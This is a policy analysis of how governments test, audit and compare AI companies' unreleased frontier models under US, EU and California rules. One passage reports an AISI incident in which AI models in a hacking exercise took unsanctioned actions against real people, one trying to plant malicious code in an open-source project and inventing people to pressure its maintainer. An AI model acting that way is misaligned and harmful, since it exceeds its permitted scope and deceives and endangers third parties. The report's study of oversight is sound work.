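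AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be due to chance. But it was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. A government that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the capabilities of Anthropic's model.

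The shorter tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the remaining one once AISI removed the limit. These scores show only the minimum each model can do.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

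In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI accepts some of the blame because, in several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its intended scope.

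The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. This is weak evidence about how the two models differ, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. It is even weaker evidence about which model is more capable. Both models had already launched, but AISI tested them without their usual filters and learned how they could behave without them, which customers could not have found out.

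### Washington's framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on testing the most capable models before release. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models qualify.

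Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order bars using this section to create compulsory licensing. Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model far ahead in mathematics or AI research would not qualify on those grounds.

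The first dispute came before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for the general public. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that three days later the government ordered both offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the new order (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The Treasury Secretary heard about the jailbreak concern in a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, not through a testing programme.

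On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration does not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

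Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. This makes sense for judging whether a release is safe, because a developer may change an early version substantially. But it leaves a government without much of the information it would need to judge how far ahead a developer is.

Suppose Birch starts using a new model internally on 1 January and plans to give it to its first partners on 1 July. Even if Birch allows the full 30 days, officials will first see the model on 1 June, after five months of internal use. They can test what a near-final version can do by then, but earlier checkpoints could have shown when its ability jumped and whether the jump came from pre-training or later reinforcement learning. If Birch distilled the product from a larger model that it keeps for its own researchers, the government may test the smaller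 model without ever seeing the larger one.

A model that a company never plans to release would not reach this review. The June order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so a conversation could begin earlier, but only if the developer starts it.

Nolan also reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the review and employees' access would be limited. If this applied to every copy, a company that relied on the model for research would lose much of its use for up to a month. That would give the company a good reason to submit the model late, which it could do because the 30 days are a maximum.

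### Who knew about Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is an example of how governments learned about a powerful model before these arrangements existed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, called it the company's most capable model to date and described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores.

| Date (2026) | Who learned of it or sought access | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff | Internal use of an early version |
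| Before the April launch | Senior US officials, including staff at CAISI and the cyber defence agency CISA | Briefings by Anthropic |
| 7 April | The public, and more than 40 organisations with access | Anthropic's announcement and limited release |
| April | AISI | Its own tests |
| By 21 April | NSA, using the model; CAISI, reportedly testing it | Access to the model |
| May | European Commission | Talks with Anthropic, without access |
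| 1 July | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An invitation that had not yet led to access |

An unnamed company official told Bloomberg that the briefings covered the model's full offensive and defensive abilities, according to *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a Bloomberg story carried by the Miami Herald. Çelebi (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already confirmed on the record that the company had briefed the administration. About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

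US officials therefore knew about the model before the public did because Anthropic chose to tell them. If the August framework had been in place, officials could have had access from 8 March, 12 days after internal use began. The delay would have been short only because Anthropic moved quickly from internal use to a limited release.

What an agency knew also depended on whether it had access to the model or only a briefing, since it could not check the company's account without access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, still could not use the model. The NSA could, although its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was suing over it.

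European officials had a harder time getting access to Anthropic's Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in May to ask for access, but an unnamed source said in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* that any decision would probably need American approval. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic required clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access.

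Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join the programme. A month later, the Commission confirmed that the agency still had no effective access after an American export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By then, Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the model for 18 weeks. The EU's enforcement powers may help it demand access from a company, but they can't make the American government lift an export ban.

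### From a test score to a lead

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month as AISI's first results for Mythos Preview, performed about as well as that model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first Mythos version. AISI's first results had made Mythos Preview look well ahead of every other model, and anyone who had tested only Anthropic's model in early April could have mistaken a lead of a few weeks for a much longer one.

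Outside evidence leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A model that far ahead of the trend can still be only weeks ahead of a competitor that has also beaten it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly measures closed models' lead over open-weight ones. It matches each open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well, then compares release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the cyber ranges. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

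The comparison uses release dates, so it leaves out the time each model spent inside its developer. The gap between the dates when the models were ready is

G = R + H_c − H_o,

where R is the gap between release dates, H_c is how long the closed model's developer held it back and H_o is how long the open model's developer did. If R is four months, H_c is three and H_o is one, the real gap is six months. AISI could use the same method for unreleased models, provided every developer submitted its best one and disclosed when it was ready. The result would still apply only to hacking, where AISI has its best tests.

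Officials also can't tell from a score what method produced it. They could estimate a company's efficiency factor if they also knew the model's training compute, but different agencies hold the scores and the compute figures. CAISI tests unreleased models, but no federal rule now requires companies to report their compute to it. The AI Office gets compute figures for systemic-risk models on the European market, but has no comparable record of testing models before release. For a few months in 2024, the Commerce Department could have combined both kinds of information, because BIS had the power to ask companies about training and CAISI's predecessor had its first testing agreements.

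Tests reveal even less about how fast a company's research is going. CAISI might find that Birch's model writes excellent training code, but whether the model has doubled the pace of Birch's research depends on how many copies Birch runs, what it lets them do and how much human checking they need. METR needed internal data and interviews to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and its estimate still had a wide range.

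### The dispute over secret review

Critics of the American framework often say it gives the executive branch and a few companies information that nobody else can check. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public can't see the framework or the government's evaluations, so it can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good. It also can't see which firms are helping to shape the rules. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models with apparent government approval.

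The objections come from opposite political directions. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that people can question them. Technology companies have also complained about opaque assessments and an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies, according to Whitford (2026) in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*.

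Confidential testing also creates a commercial problem. Under the June order, the government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get early access. A bank or software company on that list can fix its weaknesses before its competitors know the model exists. Officials who know which developer is ahead could also use that knowledge when awarding contracts or in a dispute with the company. This worry is plausible because the administration was in court with Anthropic while its agencies were seeking access to Mythos. Congress, the states and allied governments would find it hard to detect such favouritism without seeing the test results.

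There is a strong case for keeping some of the material secret. If officials published the test questions, developers could train on them and the scores would become meaningless. Details of how a model broke into a system could help criminals copy the attack, especially before anyone had fixed the flaw. Companies would also be less willing to lend the government a model without its safeguards if they expected competitors to read the results, and CAISI can't compel them to.

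None of these reasons requires keeping the rules themselves secret. AISI publishes scores, the number of attempts and the limits of its tests, and in July it disclosed its own failure. It still gets access to leading models with the filters off. The American government could publish its definition of a covered model, the number of models it has reviewed and how long before release it received them. It could also give a congressional committee the scores of unreleased models in confidence, so that at least one body outside the executive branch could check how officials were using them.

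## Checking the reports and comparing firms

Most of what governments know about unreleased models comes from the companies that own them. Even a testing institute runs only the models that developers choose to send. Officials therefore need ways to check whether a company's report is true and complete. Europe has strong powers to do this for models the AI Act covers, and California has few. In both places, models that a company has never mentioned are the hardest to check for.

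### What the AI Office can demand

*Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, contain the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documents the Act makes it keep, plus anything else needed to assess its compliance. A provider may answer through lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

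Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these tests in July 2026. Officials may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the testers did, so that the company can't learn the test questions and train on them.

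Employee-level access could reveal a good deal about a firm's lead. Officials evaluating a model Birch sells could ask to run the stronger versions it keeps for its staff, if these came from the same pre-training run. They would need a separate legal basis to test a research model that Birch trained from scratch and never put on the market.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum at 1% for misleading answers and refused access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for those. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. That would hurt a company about to launch a product, but not one that wants the model only for its own research.

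The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where these fall short. Companies may be more candid in a dialogue. But the specific fine for misleading information applies to formal requests under Article 91, so an informal answer is a weaker basis for ranking companies.

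Christoph also describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and says qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Lawmakers were worried too, and in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* they ask the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, though recitals don't bind it to do so. The Commission can hire independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, which could count against some of the people who know frontier models best.

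### Inspections and the Digital Omnibus

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office inspection powers that could help it find hidden models. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to preserve data. An early draft would have required the Office to open an investigation whenever it had reasonable suspicions, but EU governments made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

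These inspections cover the AI systems listed in the European Commission's *Article 75*, mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They do not cover general-purpose models as such. The AI Office could inspect Birch's Dublin office if it suspected that Birch's chatbot broke the rules for AI systems, but it could not use this power to search for a model for which Birch should have filed a notification.

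| Power | Does it apply to general-purpose models? | Main limit when looking for a hidden lead |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Yes | Officials must need the answer to assess compliance |
| Evaluation, including weights and source code | Yes | The Act must cover the model |
| Fine | Yes | The Commission must establish a breach |
| On-site inspection | No, only to certain systems built on them | Premises in the EU only |

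The AI Office may have a way around this. If Birch's Dublin staff use a research agent built on an unreleased model, Birch has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use, and the office could order Birch to provide access to that system. But the Act imposes few duties on a system that writes training code, and its duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so officials would struggle to name a rule they suspected Birch of breaking. If they found evidence of an unreleased model during a lawful inspection, however, they could probably use that evidence to enforce the rules on models, because Article 75a allows them to use what they collect for the purposes of the Act.

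### False statements in California

California relies on the threat of punishment. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates SB 53, including by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the European limit would be about $600 million.

The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for one false statement would be at most $100,000, far less than a lead over competitors might be worth. A company that lied every quarter would commit several violations, and the damage to its reputation could cost it more than the fines. But nobody routinely checks the summaries. Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to run a model or demand test results, and the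 Attorney General needs some reason to investigate.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this criticism soon after the law passed. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report that preceded SB 53, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to how tobacco companies had misled the public.

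*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and twelve co-writers, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a law that lets public bodies verify companies' claims. That is generous, because the law gives the state ways to punish a false claim but no regular way to find one. The report does acknowledge that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate and get enough information about serious incidents. It also argues that early decisions, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be, will shape the state's approach for years. The state has gained some expertise, since one of the report's writers now works at Cal OES, while another works at Anthropic.

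California's legislature passed another bill, SB 813, about two months before the Carnegie report appeared. It would require the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubts that such laws can keep up with the technology. He says the new organisations would test models before release. Certification would help a company find a credible tester, but it wouldn't by itself make the company hand over a model it never meant to release.

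### Asking about a model nobody has mentioned

A regulator normally decides whether the law covers an activity, then demands information, then checks compliance. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal models. To know whether the law covers a model, officials need facts such as its training compute and how the company uses it. But they can't compel the company to provide those facts until they know that the law covers the model.

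Their clearest example is the proposed federal act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a highly capable internal model for years, in breach of the act, unless an employee disclosed it or the company released it.

The argument is strongest for a company like Cedar, the imaginary laboratory with billions in investment and no customers. Officials already know about OpenAI and Google, so the difficulty with those companies is knowing what to ask. The AI Office could ask every provider to list all the models it has trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including any it hasn't notified to the Office. This is arguably a fair way to check compliance with the duty to notify. A company might refuse because it believes the Act doesn't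 cover its internal models, but if every other provider had said it had no unnotified models, the refusal would suggest that this company had some.

New York will require companies to register, which partly solves the problem by identifying the companies, though not their models. Standing reports help more, because a company must file them whether or not anyone suspects it of anything. But the company writes the report and could leave out a model, so officials need evidence from another source to catch omissions.

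Computing records could be used to check a company's reports. A company that owns or rents chips has purchase records, electricity bills and cloud invoices. Suppose Birch has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for 90 days at 40% of full speed. They would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If Birch can account for only 1.9 × 10^26 in training, experiments and service to customers, about 1.2 × 10^26 is unaccounted for, which is enough to train a model above California's threshold.

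That gap would justify asking Birch about it, but it wouldn't prove that Birch had hidden a model. If the chips ran at 30% of full speed, the gap would shrink to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it would grow to 2 × 10^26. A more efficient training method would also make a model easier to hide. If Birch's method were five times as efficient as published ones, it could use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one trained with published methods and about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

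Kwon and Casper suggest two other approaches. Companies could keep auditable records of every change to an internal model, which would help officials reconstruct what happened between reports. Alternatively, duties could begin once a company had used a certain amount of compute to run a model. This threshold would be hard to manipulate, but it might cover a weak model that thousands of employees use and miss a strong one that only a few researchers run.

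### The White House accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, SpaceX's AI business. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

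The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
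| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before its auditor had examined any models. The five commitments also don't include giving the government the auditor's findings.

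How much the audits reveal will depend on what the companies let the auditors see. An auditor who reads only the company's safety policies can check whether they are sensible and complete. To find out whether a report to a government left out a stronger model, the auditor would need much more:

| Claim to check | What the auditor would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company listed all its models | Records of training runs and stored weights | The company might keep some on a cluster the auditor doesn't know about |
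| The compute figure is right | Chip inventories, job logs and cloud invoices | Staff might record a training run as a set of experiments |
| The model is no more capable than reported | Access to run it, without safeguards, on new tests | Poor testing might miss abilities |
| Internal use began when the company says | Logs showing who used which version and when | The company might have deleted early logs |
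| The written account is complete | Private interviews with researchers | Staff might fear for their jobs |

A company might reasonably refuse to let an outsider copy these records, but the auditor could inspect them on the company's premises. Independence is harder to secure because the company chooses the auditor, pays for the work and can choose someone else next year. OpenAI also decided what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the July incident. An auditor with a public duty to report omissions to a regulator would be in a stronger position, but the accord's published deadlines don't create that duty.

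Auditors could know more than governments about which company is ahead. If the same firm audited Alder and Birch, its staff might see both companies' best internal models, but their contracts would almost certainly forbid them to tell anyone how the two compared.

### Employees who speak up

An employee can reveal a model that a report left out. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 also requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. They found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

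Such protection depends on employees noticing the problem, understanding that it matters legally and accepting a risk to their careers. They may work on only a small part of a project. SB 53 also keeps the summaries sent to Cal OES confidential, so a researcher who knows about a model may never learn that their employer didn't report it.

Whether SB 53 protects staff who raise concerns also depends on whom they tell. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but METR is a private organisation, so an employee who took a concern there might not be protected. A company needs to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, but an outside evaluator can't do its work if staff are afraid to talk to it.

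### When testing less means reporting less

A company can also avoid reporting a risk by not assessing it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. California's duty works this way, since it covers a summary of "any assessment".

The effect can be large even if nobody lies. Suppose Birch's model has a 5% chance of completing a difficult cyberattack on each attempt. It has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 100 attempts. A company that stops after five attempts can usually report truthfully that its model never completed the attack.

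Companies do have reasons to test properly. They want to avoid accidents, and a court might be harsh with a company that deliberately kept itself ignorant. They also need to measure their models' abilities to improve them. Birch may therefore skimp on tests for catastrophic risk while measuring mathematics and coding every day. Governments could ask for the results companies already collect for business reasons, which they can't easily stop collecting. Those results would also be more useful for detecting a lead.

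Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch. They also note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that say little. A common minimum standard would help with both problems, because a careful company would no longer look worse for having tested more.

### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer a product's quality from the seller's silence. A seller with an excellent product will prove its quality, because otherwise buyers will assume it is average. Once the best sellers have disclosed, buyers expect less of the rest, so the next best disclose too. This continues until only the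 worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

The same reasoning can apply to unreleased models. Suppose four companies have internal models that are 0, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead of their products, and each wants that lead to look as small as possible to avoid scrutiny. If all four stayed silent, officials would assume the average lead, 5.25 months, for each. The companies at 0 and 3 months would rather prove their true figures. Officials would then assume an average of 9 months for the remaining two, so the company at 6 months would disclose as well. Only the company at 12 months would stay silent, and officials would infer its lead from that silence.

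This depends on disclosure having no downside. Suppose each company would dislike revealing its secrets as much as having officials think it was 5 months further ahead. The company at 0 months would still disclose, since silence would make it look 5.25 months ahead. Officials would then assume an average of 7 months for the other three. For the company at 3 months, disclosure would be as bad as appearing 8 months ahead, so it would stay silent. So would the other two, and officials couldn't tell the company 3 months ahead from the one 12 months ahead.

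To interpret a company's silence, officials also need to know what the company wants. A company raising money may want to appear far ahead of its rivals, in which case silence would suggest that it had little to show. OpenAI announced its mathematics results even though nobody required it to. Officials must also be confident that the company knows the answer, since it may be silent because it hasn't tested its model.

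Silence is also weak evidence when almost everyone is silent. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a company has a large hidden lead. If companies with such a lead stay silent 95% of the time and other companies 90% of the time, silence raises the estimate only to about 10.5%. If the others stayed silent just 10% of the time, it would raise the estimate to about 51%. A government can make silence more informative by asking every company the same question and accepting "none" as an answer, so that a company that refuses to answer stands out. SB 53 doesn't ask companies whether they have an unreleased model more capable than their products, so their silence about this reveals almost nothing.

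### Who holds which piece

Even if every report were true, someone would still have to put them side by side. At present the evidence is scattered:

| Body | What it may hold on unreleased models | What it lacks for comparing companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Compute figures, internal versions of models on the EU market, answers about incidents | Models outside the Act; results from a common test |
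| Cal OES | Summaries of risks from internal use | Compute, capability scores, methods |
| California's Attorney General | OpenAI's answers to subpoenas | Similar evidence from other companies |
| CAISI and other US agencies | Test results for models that developers submit | Compute; assurance that each developer sent its best model |
| AISI | Test results, mainly for models already on sale or near release | The same |
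| METR and company auditors | Detailed internal evidence, usually on one company at a time | Permission to share or combine it |

Europe could give the United States some of its information. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. But CAISI has no regulatory power, so a company could object that sending its files there was unlawful. It could also object if CAISI wanted the files to study competition between companies, since the Commission collected them to enforce safety rules.

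Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some American state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which may be the reports most relevant to national security. They imagine an Illinois agency holding important findings that it can't share and lacks the expertise to act on. New York's office will have a broader power to pass reports to other governments. If that power covers internal-use summaries, the office could share from 2027 what California's law may prevent Cal OES from sending, at least for models with some connection to New York.

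Sharing would be of limited help, because each agency may hold data on a different version of a model. The AI Office might have the training compute of Birch's product while CAISI had test scores for a later version. Dividing one by the other would give a meaningless estimate of Birch's efficiency. Officials would need a common way of identifying models and versions, which no public rule requires. Christoph mentions an international network that is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but each government would still have to decide whether to share its results.

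### Could anyone rank the companies?

No government body can currently rank companies reliably by how capable their unreleased models are. CAISI comes closest in practice, since it could rank the models its five partner companies send it, at least on hacking. The AI Office has stronger legal powers. In principle, it could demand employee-level access to every provider's most capable covered model and test them all in the same month. It has not announced such an exercise, and would have to justify it as a way to assess compliance or systemic risk.

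Test dates would matter a great deal. If published methods become twice as efficient every eight months, they improve by about 30% in three months. Suppose CAISI tested Alder's model in March and Birch's in June, and estimated that Birch was 30% more efficient. Alder might have caught up by June, so the result wouldn't show that Birch was ahead.

A fair comparison would use each company's strongest internal model on the same day, with the same tests and the same amount of computing per question. Officials would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model, to tell whether a company was ahead because of better methods or more compute. They could then rank the companies separately for hacking, mathematics and AI research, since one company might lead in the first and trail in the others. An overall ranking would require a judgement about which abilities matter most. If officials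 didn't know about a company's best model, they would rank that company too low and couldn't detect the error from the scores.
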